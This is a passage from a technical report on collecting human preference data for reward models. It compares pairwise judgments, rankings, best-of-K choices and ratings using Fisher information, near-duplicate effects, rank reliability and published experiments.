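| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.83 | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.43 | 1.60 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.3 | 8.81 | 1.71 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 | 12.34 | 1.78 | 1.37 |

Adding a ninth response to a ranking adds eight implied pairs, but only as much information as 1.78 independent pairs. Treating all 36 pairs in a nine-response ranking as independent overstates the evidence almost threefold.

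Still, each additional response adds slightly more than the one before, and the amount added approaches 2. Under these assumptions, ranking more responses helps at any K, so any reason to stop must come from human error, the cost of annotation, near-duplicate responses or the need for varied prompts.

Suppose a developer can pay annotators to read 36,000 responses. The annotators could judge 18,000 pairs, which would provide 18,000 pair equivalents. They could instead produce 9,000 rankings of four, which would provide 34,500, or 4,000 rankings of nine, which would provide about 49,400. Rankings of four thus provide almost twice as much as pairs, and rankings of any length provide less than four times as much.

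A long ranking saves reading, but if most of the work lies in comparing responses, it may yield less information than separate pairs for the same effort. Sorting four responses can take five yes-or-no comparisons, because there are 24 possible orders and four comparisons can distinguish only 16. Sorting nine can take 19. The same numbers of comparisons on separate pairs of equally good responses would yield 5 and 19 pair equivalents, instead of the 3.83 and 12.34 from ranking.

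### Naming only the best, or the best and the worst

A best-of-K choice is worth 2(1 − 1/K) pair equivalents, which stays below 2 however many responses the annotator sees. The best of four is worth 1.5 and the best of a hundred 1.98. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 best-of-four choices for summarization, which were worth at most 90,000 comparisons of equally good summaries. Full rankings of the same summaries would have been worth up to 230,000.

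In a top-m ranking, the annotator orders only the best m of the K responses. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) treats this as the general case, with a best-of-K choice at m = 1 and a full ranking at m = K. Each extra place adds between 1 and 2 pair equivalents, so ranking the top three of nine gives 5.24. The number of places the annotator fills matters much more than the number of responses on the screen. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that learn while serving customers. The smallest achievable loss from showing inferior items falls as people rank more of the top places, but it doesn't depend on how many items the system may show at once.

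An annotator can also name the best and the worst. With four responses, this orders every pair except the middle two, or five of the six pairs. If the annotator picks the best of four, then the worst of the remaining three by the same rule with the signs of the rewards reversed, the two picks are worth 1.5 and 1.33. Their total of 2.83 is 74% of the value of a full ranking.

If the picks instead come from an underlying Plackett-Luce ranking, the total is 3.58. In that model, the random part of the private values has a long upper tail and a short lower one, so a mediocre response often comes first by chance, but a good response rarely comes last. Last place is therefore stronger evidence than first. A designer should plan with 2.83 unless a pilot shows that annotators identify the worst response as reliably as this model predicts.

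### When the responses differ in quality

Treating the answers as equally good is an approximation that gives upper limits. If the egg answers have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a full ranking is worth 2.58 pair equivalents instead of 3.83, and a best-of-four choice is worth 1.04 instead of 1.5. The values fall because some outcomes are nearly certain in advance. For example, A beats D 95% of the time, so comparing those two is worth only 0.18 pair equivalents.

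Separate pairs lose even more information when the answers vary in quality. A pair picked at random from the four egg answers is worth 0.56 on average, so the full ranking is worth 4.6 such pairs, compared with 3.83 when the answers are equally good. This is because random pairs often match a good answer with a terrible one, while an annotator ranking all four usually picks the best answer first and then chooses among answers that are closer together. When quality varies, the table therefore overstates how much information a ranking contains and understates its advantage over random pairs.

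If the items differ so much that everyone ranks them the same way, Fisher information about the gaps falls almost to zero, because the ranking probabilities hardly depend on the exact gaps. The ranking is still useful to a developer who needs only the order, and log₂(K!) bits is a better guide to its value for that purpose.

### What estimation theory implies for K

Hajek and colleagues study a pool of N items with unknown rewards, in which each of M people ranks K items. For any unbiased estimate r̂ of the rewards r, they prove that the expected squared error, added up over the items, is in the worst case at least

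$$\frac{1}{1-H_K/K}\cdot\frac{(N-1)^2}{MK}$$

MK is the total number of items that people place in rankings. If the budget fixes that total, K affects only the first factor. That factor is 4 for pairs, 2.09 for rankings of four and 1.46 for rankings of nine, and it approaches 1 for very long rankings. Hajek and colleagues also show that standard maximum-likelihood fitting comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error when the designer assigns items to people at random and MK is large enough. A larger pool of items therefore always requires more placements, and longer rankings reduce the number only by a constant factor.

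Their simulation held the number of placements fixed by generating between 16 and 128 full rankings of 1,024 items and cutting each one into shorter lists of equal length, from 512 items down to two. The error for pairs was about four times the error for full rankings when the items were equally good, as the formula predicts, and about six times when the rewards ranged from −2 to 2. Ranking therefore helped more when quality varied, as with the egg answers.

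For best-of-K choices, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, find that the squared error scales as N²/n, where n is the number of judgments, and that K changes only a constant factor. They assume small sets, citing psychological work that recommends no more than seven options. Their upper and lower bounds on the constant are too far apart to determine the best K, and they call for a more refined analysis. When the items are equally good, the squared error is inversely proportional to the 2(1 − 1/K) in the table, so best-of-four choices give two-thirds the squared error of the same number of pairwise comparisons.

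Which items are compared with each other can matter more than the size of the sets. For pairs, Shah and colleagues show that the worst-case error keeps its N²/n rate if every item is compared with every other, or if all items are compared with one common item. If the items are compared in a chain (the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on), the worst-case error grows at least as fast as N³/n. Errors accumulate along the chain, so comparisons between neighbours give only an imprecise estimate of the difference between its two ends.

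This affects the choice of cross-prompt comparisons used to give all prompts a common level. A designer can compare one reference response with a response to each of the other prompts instead of linking the prompts in a chain, and this takes no more comparisons. The reference should be of middling quality, since comparisons with near-certain outcomes carry little information. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that both analyses allow any assignment of items to positions and that their bounds are not sharp in general, so the penalty for a chain may be smaller in a given collection.

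Both analyses also assume that an item can appear in many people's lists, but most responses in preference data appear in only one. The same pair equivalents still hold in the simple case where the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and length. A choice among m equally good responses then gives information about the weights in proportion to the features' variance within the set. If the responses are drawn independently, this variance averages 1 − 1/m times the variance across all possible responses to the prompt, so a full ranking of K responses is again worth 2(K − H_K) pairs.

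That calculation measures the amount of information, but not the range of prompts it covers. Nine answers about eggs may differ in accuracy and length, but ranking them provides no information about what makes computer code good. In the earlier budget, the 4,000 rankings of nine cover 4,000 prompts, while the 18,000 pairs cover 18,000. A developer whose model has a wide range of uses may reasonably accept fewer pair equivalents to cover more prompts. Meta chose pairs for this reason.

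### Near-duplicates in larger sets

Larger sets also make it less plausible that the odds between two responses don't depend on the other options, as Plackett-Luce assumes (independence of irrelevant alternatives). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing a person's favourite pet when half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. People choose "dog" and "cat" equally often when those are the only options. If "feline" is added, "dog" should still get half the choices, while "cat" and "feline" should get a quarter each because they mean the same thing. A Plackett-Luce model with equal rewards for all three predicts a third each.

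Responses from the same language model often mean nearly the same thing. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and annotators choose the best of three answers, one long and two short and almost identical. The short answers get 30% each and the long one gets 40%. The fitted model then puts the long answer ahead of each short one by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, although most people prefer short answers. With only one answer of each length, the short one would correctly lead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

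Xu and colleagues prove a general version for two styles, when people care only about the style and the reward model gives every response in a style the same reward. Let ζ be the share of the preferred style among the language model's responses. With enough best-of-K choices, the reward favours the wrong style if the share of people who prefer the right one is below

$$F(\zeta)=\frac{\zeta-\zeta^K}{1-\zeta^K-(1-\zeta)^K}$$

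This threshold is the average share of the preferred style in sets that contain both styles. If the language model uses the preferred style 80% of the time, that style needs the support of more than 50% of people when K = 2, 60% when K = 3, 66% when K = 4 and 77% when K = 9. The problem is worse when the model already writes mostly in the preferred style, because the responses in that style split the vote.

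To test this, Xu and colleagues used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and generated concise responses with GPT-3.5 and more informative ones with GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30%. They trained one reward model on 800 choices between a GPT-3.5 response and a GPT-4 response, and another on 800 choices among one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats.

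On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, and the one trained on sets of four did so less than half the time. Both models learned from the same number of judgments, so the larger sets did harm even though annotators saw twice as many responses. Xu and colleagues report similar results on other prompts. But they put three similar responses in every set, which is close to the worst case, and annotators picked only the best of the four.

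Full rankings largely avoid the error. In the example with two short answers and one long one, suppose people rank the two short answers next to each other in random order. The long answer then comes last in 60% of rankings and first in 40%. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to these rankings correctly puts the short answers ahead, but by log 2 = 0.69 when the lead should be 0.41. This smaller bias favors the short answers, which would come out ahead even if only 45% of people preferred them.

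Xu and colleagues suggest that converting a best-of-K choice into pairs might also help, but it doesn't in this example if the chosen response counts as beating each of the others. Of 100 annotators, the 40 who choose the long answer produce 80 wins over short answers, while the other 60 produce only 60 wins over the long one. The long answer again leads by 0.29. Removing near-duplicates before annotators see them is safer and also reduces reading.

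Even pairwise data depend on which responses the developer includes. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses B, R, G and 40% rank them R, G, B. Most people prefer B to R, so a model trained only on that pair favours B. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B wins 60% of its comparisons and R wins 70%, because everyone prefers R to G. The Bradley-Terry model then gives R the highest reward, although G is nobody's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. RLHF almost always chose B when the data covered only B and R, and almost always chose R when the data also included G.

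### Experiments that vary the length of the list

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compares full rankings with best-of-K choices in simulated driving and Lunar Lander tasks, using 25 queries that each show three or five options. Full rankings led to faster learning at both sizes, and ranking three options did as well as choosing the best of five. Ranking three should have done better based on pair equivalents (2.33 against 1.60), but those figures assume options of equal quality, and the options here probably differed. The experiment held the number of queries fixed but not the amount of work, since choosing the best of five requires looking at more options and ranking three requires a second pick.

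Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead fixed the total number of comparisons at 500 and varied how many went into each ranked list before a new one began. Their method, LiRE, inserts each new clip of a simulated robot into a list by binary search, comparing it with a clip near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ties are possible. A scripted annotator answered by checking the clips' true rewards. They measured how often the trained robot succeeded at pressing a button or pulling a lever.

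| Comparisons per list | Button press | Lever pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate pairs) | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 (one list) | 77.7% | 99.3% |

Success rose unevenly with list length, and repeated runs of the same setting often differed by more than 10 percentage points. Twenty comparisons are enough to sort about nine clips, and nine is also the most items that InstructGPT's annotators ranked in one list. The large gain on the lever task appeared with lists of about nine clips, while ten comparisons per list gave almost no gain.

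The longer lists did better although they covered fewer clips. Five hundred separate pairs contain 1,000 clips. With 100 comparisons per list, Choi and colleagues placed only about 237 clips in all, or 0.47 per comparison, but obtained 11.3 implied pairs per comparison. The calculation that sorting wastes comparisons doesn't apply here, because it assumes equally good items and a person whose judgments vary. These clips differed in quality and the scripted annotator never made a mistake, so every implied pair matched the true rewards.

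Choi and colleagues attribute the gain to second-order preference, their term for the relative strength of preferences. An error-free list shows that its first and third clips are further apart in quality than its second and third. It doesn't show whether the first and second are further apart than the second and third, so the reward model has to infer the distance between two clips from the number of clips ranked between them. That works well only if the sampled clips are spread fairly evenly in quality.

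Much of the improvement also depends on the formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities. The table uses r_A/(r_A + r_B) instead of the Bradley-Terry formula. With 500 comparisons, lists raised success on a box-closing task from 10% to 23% with Bradley-Terry and from 11% to 52% with the other formula. On turning a dial, the increases were from 50% to 66% with Bradley-Terry and from 77% to 79% with the other formula, and on pulling a lever they were from 51% to 58% and from 70% to 96%. Lists don't help on every task. On a sweeping task with 1,000 comparisons, LiRE reached 76%, while separate pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula reached 91%.

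Comparing LiRE with SeqRank, an earlier method from Hwang and colleagues (2023), is a milder test of longer lists. As Choi and colleagues describe it, SeqRank compares each new clip with one the annotator has already judged and infers further pairs from runs of consistent answers. Its lists had 2.3 distinct levels on average, against 9.3 for LiRE. With the same formula, average success across the robot-arm tasks was 62% for SeqRank and 75% for LiRE with 500 comparisons, and 67% and 83% with 1,000.

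LiRE also lost less performance than separate pairs when Choi and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the scripted answers. Random reversals are a mild test of human error, because each one affects a single comparison, whereas a person who misjudges a clip may rank it wrongly against every other clip. In their only test with human judgments, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method on a new set of button-pressing clips. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the success rate was 38% for separate pairs, 41% for SeqRank and 78% for LiRE. The annotator knew the project and was judging short clips of a robot with a clear goal, which is much easier than ranking several long answers to a question.

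## Choosing how many items to rank: what people can rank reliably

The pair equivalents calculated so far depend on annotators ordering the worst responses as carefully as the best. If annotators partly guess the lower places, long rankings lose much of their advantage.

### How a person ranks a list

To rank K responses, an annotator has to read them, remember them well enough to compare them, and sort them. The amount of reading grows in proportion to K. At the average lengths in Meta's chat data, a prompt and nine responses contain about 2,100 tokens, compared with 500 for a prompt and two responses. By the ninth response, the annotator has probably forgotten the details of the first and has to reread it or rely on a general impression.

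Sorting leaves even more room for error. Suppose each comparison is correct 88% of the time, as with a reward gap of 2. Sorting four responses can take five comparisons, and all five will be correct 53% of the time. Sorting nine responses can take 19 comparisons, and all 19 will be correct only 9% of the time.

The annotator's standard can also change partway through a list. Someone who begins by judging accuracy may read a charming answer and start to judge tone, so the finished ranking mixes two standards. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, mention that people may tire and answer more randomly as a survey goes on, and that they may be unable to assign the middle and bottom ranks accurately.

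These difficulties depend on how long the answers are as well as how many there are. A rater can see nine one-line answers about eggs on one screen, but not four page-long answers. So a fixed limit, such as the seven options that Shah and colleagues cite from psychology, is unlikely to suit both cases.

### Are the lower ranks noisier?

Researchers who study how people choose between products or services have for decades asked people to rank options. They call the Plackett-Luce model the rank-ordered logit. If the model is right, full rankings should give the same estimated gaps between options as first choices alone, but more precisely. In practice, the estimated gaps often shrink towards zero as researchers include the lower ranks.

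A common way to describe the shrinkage comes from Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*. Their model gives the k-th choice its own scale s_k, which measures how consistently people choose at that point:

$$P(\text{choice } k) = \frac{e^{s_k r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_k r(y_j)}}, \qquad s_1 = 1$$

At a scale of 0.5, a reward gap of 2 produces a 73% preference, compared with 88% at a scale of 1. The estimated scales often fall from one rank to the next, which researchers have usually taken to mean that people are less certain about the options they like less. Including such ranks can add noise, and according to Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, complete rankings may also substantially bias the estimates when some respondents can't perform the task.

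However, the falling scales may come from the model instead of the people. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated respondents who never make a ranking mistake. In one experiment, 500 respondents ranked five options by private value, and the random part of each value followed a normal distribution instead of the one that Plackett-Luce assumes. The estimated scales for the second, third and fourth choices averaged 0.82, 0.71 and 0.63, and a standard test for inconsistent ranking gave a false positive in 95% of the simulated datasets. When the random part followed the assumed distribution, the scales stayed close to 1 and the false positive rate was about 5%.

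This happens because the Plackett-Luce model assumes skewed noise. With normal noise, which is symmetric, good responses land near the bottom more often than the model predicts. The model can fit these rankings only by assuming that people were careless in the lower ranks.

One way to check this is to reverse the rankings and refit the model, starting from the worst response. If the noise is symmetric, the scales should fall in much the same way in both directions. If people are guessing at the bottom, the first choice in the reversed ranking is the noisiest, so the later scales should fall less or even rise.

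Another option is to fit a rank-ordered probit, which assumes normal noise. Nair, Bhat and colleagues fitted this model to two sets of human rankings in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The estimated scale fell significantly at several ranks under the usual model but at none under the probit. Nair and colleagues take this as very strong evidence that the usual model produced the decline. But the probit estimates also suggested a decline at every rank, and 91 students are too few to rule one out.

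The second set contains 903 rankings from minibus operators in Hong Kong, who ranked four hypothetical buses. Here the scales fell significantly even in the probit, though by much less than in the usual model. Each bus had eight attributes, such as price, range and horsepower, so ranking the buses was probably more like comparing chatbot answers than ranking familiar consoles. People's lower ranks may well be less reliable when the options take effort to compare, but the usual estimates exaggerate the decline.

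### What a decline would cost

The Fisher information in a choice is proportional to the square of its scale. If the scale falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.5 over the three choices in a ranking of four equally good responses, the ranking is worth

$$2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1^2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 0.7^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5^2\right) = 2.40$$

pair equivalents instead of 3.83. The last choice, between the two worst responses, contributes 0.25 instead of 1. These scales are illustrative, since no study has measured them for people ranking chatbot answers.

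A developer who fits an ordinary Plackett-Luce model to such rankings, without the extra scales, loses slightly more information. For responses of similar quality, the ranking is worth 2.24 pair equivalents and the learned gaps are about 23% too small. This shrinkage matters most when the developer mixes rankings of different lengths, because the gaps learned from longer rankings shrink more.

The table below extends the calculation to other list lengths. It assumes that the scale falls by the same percentage at each choice.

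| K | No decline | Scale falls 10% per choice | Scale falls 30% per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.14 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.24 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 5.43 | 4.22 | 2.77 |
| 7 | 8.81 | 5.83 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 12.34 | 7.02 | 3.40 |

With a 30% fall, a ranking of any length provides less information than four pairs, and treating a ranking of nine as 36 pairs overstates the evidence more than tenfold. Lists of three or four then provide the most information per response read. With a 10% fall, the best length is about six.

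All these figures assume that people pick the best of four as consistently as they pick the better of two. If the longer list makes even the first choice harder, the loss applies to every choice. In the example worth 2.40, lowering all three scales by 9% removes the ranking's advantage per response read over separate pairs.

If the apparent decline comes from normal noise instead, the ranking keeps its information but spreads it differently across the ranks. The next table gives the value of three judgments of four equally good responses. The middle column assumes that people pick the worst response with a scale of 0.7. The normal-noise column assumes that they never make a ranking mistake.

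| Judgment (K = 4) | Plackett-Luce, steady scale | Plackett-Luce, falling scale | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| Best and worst | 2.83 | 2.15 | 3.33 |
| Full ranking | 3.83 | 2.40 | 3.61 |

Ordering the middle two responses is the annotator's hardest decision, but it may contribute the least. Under either of the less favourable assumptions, it adds less than 0.3 pair equivalents.

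### An experiment with six interfaces

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compare pairs and rankings directly. They wrote the paper in 2022 and published it four years later. They studied systems that propose a few options, ask a person to judge them, and use the answer to choose the next options. Their six interfaces asked participants to do one of the following:

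- rate one option with a slider;
- choose between two options, with no obligation to prefer either;
- rate several options, each with its own slider;
- rank several options without ties;
- rank several options with ties allowed;
- place several options on a labelled scale running from "Terrible" to "Excellent", with ties allowed, which gives a ranking with distances.

All six also had an "I don't know" option. The lists had about four options, judging by the ratio of time per round to time per option.

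Participants gave feedback on summaries of three news articles or on the colours of three photographs, for up to 20 rounds each. The options in the first four rounds came from a preset spread of settings, and an optimizer chose the later ones. After the fourth round, participants could stop when they were satisfied. Ou and colleagues collected data from 635 people and kept 360 (30 for each combination of interface and task) after excluding those who answered too quickly or failed other quality checks.

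Rankings took longer per round. By the fitted models' estimates, a pair of summaries took about 40 seconds and a ranking with distances took 67. For photos, the times were about 7 and 22 seconds. To justify its extra time, a ranking must therefore be worth at least 1.7 pairs with summaries and 3.1 pairs with photos. The discounted value of 2.40 pairs is enough for summaries but not for photos. This fits the earlier point that ranking saves the most when each judgment requires a lot of shared reading, since participants had to understand the article whether they judged two summaries or four.

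People also spent a similar amount of time on each summary, about 19 seconds in pairs and 17 or 18 in rankings, so they probably weren't skimming the longer lists. The paper also reports no difference in time per photo, but its statistics show about 3.4 seconds in pairs and 5.5 in rankings.

Ou and colleagues tested four main hypotheses, with mixed results:

- **Pairs would beat single ratings.** This mostly held. Participants who compared pairs needed fewer rounds and less time per option.
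- **Lists would beat smaller sets.** Several sliders needed fewer rounds than one slider, but neither sliders nor rankings in lists clearly improved the search, and each round took longer.
- **Rankings would beat several sliders, and allowing ties would beat forbidding them.** Neither change made a clear difference to time, rounds or search performance.
- **Rankings with distances would beat the other formats.** The paper concludes that they produced higher utility in both tasks. Its statistics support this for photos. For summaries, they show higher utility for pairs and no significant difference from the other two kinds of ranking.

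The satisfaction results are also hard to use. For summaries, the text gives average scores of 64 out of 100 for pairs and 74 for rankings with ties, but the fitted model gives 69 and 59, so they disagree about which method was more satisfying. Participants who judged photos rated their feedback about 14 points clearer when ranking with distances than when choosing between pairs, but there was no such difference for summaries.

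The clearest result came from the summary task, where participants who had to rank without ties chose "I don't know" about once per article, compared with about once every six articles when ties were allowed. Many apparently chose it to avoid inventing a preference. For photos, the increase was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The paper also reports that people express more ties in lists than in pairs. But a list of four contains six pairs, so it offers six times as many chances to tie. Adjusting for this reverses the result for summaries. Participants tied about a quarter of the pairs they saw separately, and about a sixth of the pairs within a ranking with distances.

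The experiment provides less evidence about how well people rank. Nobody judged the same list twice, so it didn't measure reliability. The slider, pair and ranking interfaces used different optimizers, so differences between those groups may come from the optimizers rather than the interfaces. The three ranking interfaces shared an optimizer, but it used only the order and discarded ties, so the experiment couldn't test how useful ties or distances are as data. The summaries were short, and participants were searching for a result they liked. Annotators judging long answers for a reward model have a harder task and no satisfying result to stop at. The timings are useful for planning a pilot, but the paper's conclusion favoring rankings with distances needs a separate test on reward-model data.

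### Making the task easier

A designer can often reduce the difficulty without shortening the list, by changing how the annotator builds the ranking.

| Procedure | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sort into grades, then order within each grade | A full ranking and a rough grade for each response | Accuracy near the grade boundaries |
| Insert responses one at a time by pairwise comparison | A full ranking and every comparison made | Protection against an early mistake |
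| Pick the best and the worst | Two firm choices, which order 2K − 3 pairs | The order of the middle responses |
| Rank only the top few | The order of the best responses | The order of the rest |
| Allow ties | Which responses the annotator can't separate | Slight preferences that a forced choice would reveal |
| Allow "don't know" | Which judgments the annotator couldn't make | Judgments that the annotator skips to save effort |

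Grading responses before ranking them replaces one large sorting task with several small ones. If an annotator puts nine responses into three equal grades, ordering them within the grades takes at most nine comparisons instead of 19. The annotator also has to grade all nine responses, but only needs to keep one in mind at a time. The main risk is that a response in the wrong grade stays there, so the interface should let annotators move responses between grades at the end. The grades are also a kind of score, which raises the question of what to do when they disagree with the order.

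Insertion, which Choi and colleagues used for robot clips, suits long answers because it needs only two responses on the screen at once. It skips comparisons whose results can be inferred from earlier ones, so it can't reveal contradictions in an annotator's choices. If an annotator wrongly prefers a new response to the one in the middle of the list, the response goes into the upper half, and the remaining comparisons to place it are all made there. Repeating the comparison for each pair of neighbours at the end catches some of these mistakes and adds K − 1 comparisons.

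People who pick only the best and worst items don't have to order the middle of the list. This orders only 15 of the 36 pairs when K = 9, so it works best with short lists. In best-worst scaling, researchers use this method to score a fixed set of items, showing each item in several different lists. An item's score is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A response picked as best in three of its eight lists and worst in one has a score of 0.25. In most preference datasets, each response appears only once, so researchers can use the choices but not these scores.

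A forced choice can hide how often people have no preference. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), Montreal residents compared pictures of public spaces from an image generator before and after it was trained on local preferences. They preferred the trained model 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Leaving out the neutral answers gives the trained model a 70% win rate, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. Counting each neutral answer as half a vote for each side lowers the win rate to 60% and the gap to 0.39. If residents had been forced to choose and had guessed when they were neutral, the win rate would also have been about 60%, but the data would not have shown that they had no preference in more than half of the comparisons. Mushkani argues that developers should treat this neutrality as a finding instead of forcing it into the training.

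"Equally good" and "don't know" should be separate options. An annotator who finds two correct answers equally useful has given evidence that the gap in quality is small, but one who can't check either answer has given no evidence about the gap. The developer should send pairs the annotator can't check to someone with more expertise. A slider doesn't identify these pairs because its midpoint could mean "equally good" or "don't know".

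Unranked responses also need their own label. If an annotator ranks only the top three of nine responses, the other six are worse than those three but aren't tied with one another. The rank-ordered logit command in the statistics package Stata treats incomplete rankings this way. A data file that gives all six responses fourth place would wrongly record 15 pairwise ties.

### Signs that a list is too long

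Ties in the middle of the ranking are an early sign that the list is too long, but some occur because the responses are close in quality. If the quality of nine responses follows a bell curve, the expected gap between the fourth and fifth is only half the gap between the first and second. Showing some of the tied responses again as separate pairs helps distinguish the two causes. If annotators can now tell the responses apart, the length of the list caused the ties.

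Position effects are easier to detect. When the interface shuffles the responses, each position on the screen should have the same average rank, which is 5 for a list of nine. If responses in the first position average 4, annotators are favouring what they read first. Recording the starting order also helps when the interface is drag-and-drop. A careful ranking of four responses has a 1 in 24 chance of matching its starting order, but for nine responses the chance is 1 in 362,880, so an annotator who returns a list of nine unchanged has almost certainly skipped it.

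The most direct way to test how many responses annotators can rank reliably is to have them rank some lists twice, with the responses shuffled and enough time in between to forget their answers. Even reliable annotators will change their minds about close responses. If two neighbours in the ranking have a reward gap of 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the two judgments will agree only 61% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, agreement falls to 53%, where chance is 50%. Low agreement in the lower ranks may therefore mean that those responses are close in quality, not that the list is too long. To check, the developer should also have annotators judge the same neighbours twice as separate pairs. If agreement is much higher in the pairs, the annotators can judge these responses but not in a list of this length, and the developer should put fewer responses in each list (a smaller K) or stop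 collecting the lower ranks.

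## Deciding whether to collect scores as well

An annotator who has just ranked four responses has already read them, so scoring them adds little reading. Scores would indicate how good each response is, which a ranking doesn't record, and give a direct estimate of how far apart the responses are. But people disagree about what the numbers mean, which introduces an error that rankings avoid. Whether scores are worth collecting depends on the size of that error and whether the developer can cancel it out.

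### How people use a rating scale

Two annotators can agree on the order of the egg answers and give them quite different scores. A lenient annotator might give A, B, C and D scores of 5, 5, 4 and 2, while a severe one gives 4, 3, 1 and 1. Both sets of scores also lose part of the order because the scale only runs from 1 to 5, so the lenient annotator ties A with B and the severe one ties C with D.

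Experts differ in this way too. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5, and let them consult reference paintings for each score throughout. Individual experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The experts worked in three panels that judged different paintings, which may explain part of the range.

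Scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of chatbot responses on a seven-point scale. About 80% of the responses scored above the midpoint of 4, and many scored 7. As language models improve, more responses will reach the top of any fixed scale, but best-of-n sampling will still require choosing between them.

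*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives better evidence than the early RLHF papers that comparing is easier than scoring. In its experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, comparisons were less noisy per judgment than scores across a variety of tasks, and typically faster. But each comparison usually provided less information, since it left out the size of the difference.

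*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) studies an extreme case of miscalibration, in which two reviewers' scales may differ in any way. Each reviewer scores one of two papers, assigned at random, and the question is whether the scores can identify the better paper more often than guessing. Suppose one reviewer would give the worse paper 1 and the better paper 2, while the other would give them 8 and 9. Choosing the paper with the higher score always selects the second reviewer's paper, which is the better one only half the time.

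A randomised rule does slightly better. On a ten-point scale, it chooses the first reviewer's paper with probability 1/2 + (y₁ − y₂)/18, where y₁ and y₂ are the two scores. The rule is right 56% of the time for these reviewers, and it beats guessing for any two reviewers who give better papers higher scores. Even badly miscalibrated scores therefore contain some information, but having each reviewer score both papers is far more useful.

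### When comparing beats scoring

Suppose a score equals a response's quality plus noise with standard deviation s. If one person scores two responses, the difference between the scores estimates the gap in quality with variance 2s². If the person compares the responses instead, they perceive the gap with noise of standard deviation d but report only which response is better.

With normal noise, as in Thurstone's model, a comparison of two nearly equal responses has Fisher information of 2/(πd²). Many comparisons therefore estimate the gap as precisely as the same number of direct measurements with variance πd²/2. Comparing is better than scoring both responses when

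$$\frac{\pi d^2}{2} < 2s^2, \qquad \text{that is, when } d < 1.13\,s$$

If someone compares two responses by silently scoring each one, d = √2 s, or 1.41s. The comparison then provides only 64% of the information in the two scores. It can make up for this only if seeing the responses side by side reduces the noise by at least 20%.

Scores are more useful relative to comparisons when the gap between two responses is large. When the gap is twice d, the outcome of a comparison is nearly certain, and its Fisher information is about a fifth of what it is for equal responses. The scores are as precise as they are for equal responses, unless they reach the end of the scale.

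If different people score the two responses, their personal offsets add noise to the estimated gap, which favours comparisons. If s is 1 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 0.8, the variance of the estimated gap rises from 2 to 3.28. A comparison by one person has an effective variance of 3.14, even if seeing the responses side by side doesn't help.

In their later analysis of pairwise comparisons, Shah and colleagues prove more generally that, with equal numbers of scores and comparisons, the worst-case error depends in the same way on the number of judgments and the number of items in both formats. Which format is better therefore depends only on the two noise levels and the range of the true values, so collecting more data doesn't change the answer.

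### What averaging can and cannot fix

Suppose m annotators each score the same K responses to a prompt. Each score contains independent noise with standard deviation s, and each annotator adds a personal offset with standard deviation t to every score. The errors are then

$$\text{gap: } \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{m}}, \qquad \text{mean over the responses: } \sqrt{\frac{t^2}{m}+\frac{s^2}{mK}}$$

The first formula has no offset term because the offset cancels when one of an annotator's scores is subtracted from another. If different people score each response, the error in the gap is √(2(s² + t²)/m) instead. The table assumes score noise of 1 and offsets of 0.8, both in points on the scale.

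| Who scores what | Error of a gap | Error of the mean over the responses |
|---|---|---|
| The same 3 people score all 4 responses | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| The same 3 people score all 9 responses | 0.82 | 0.50 |
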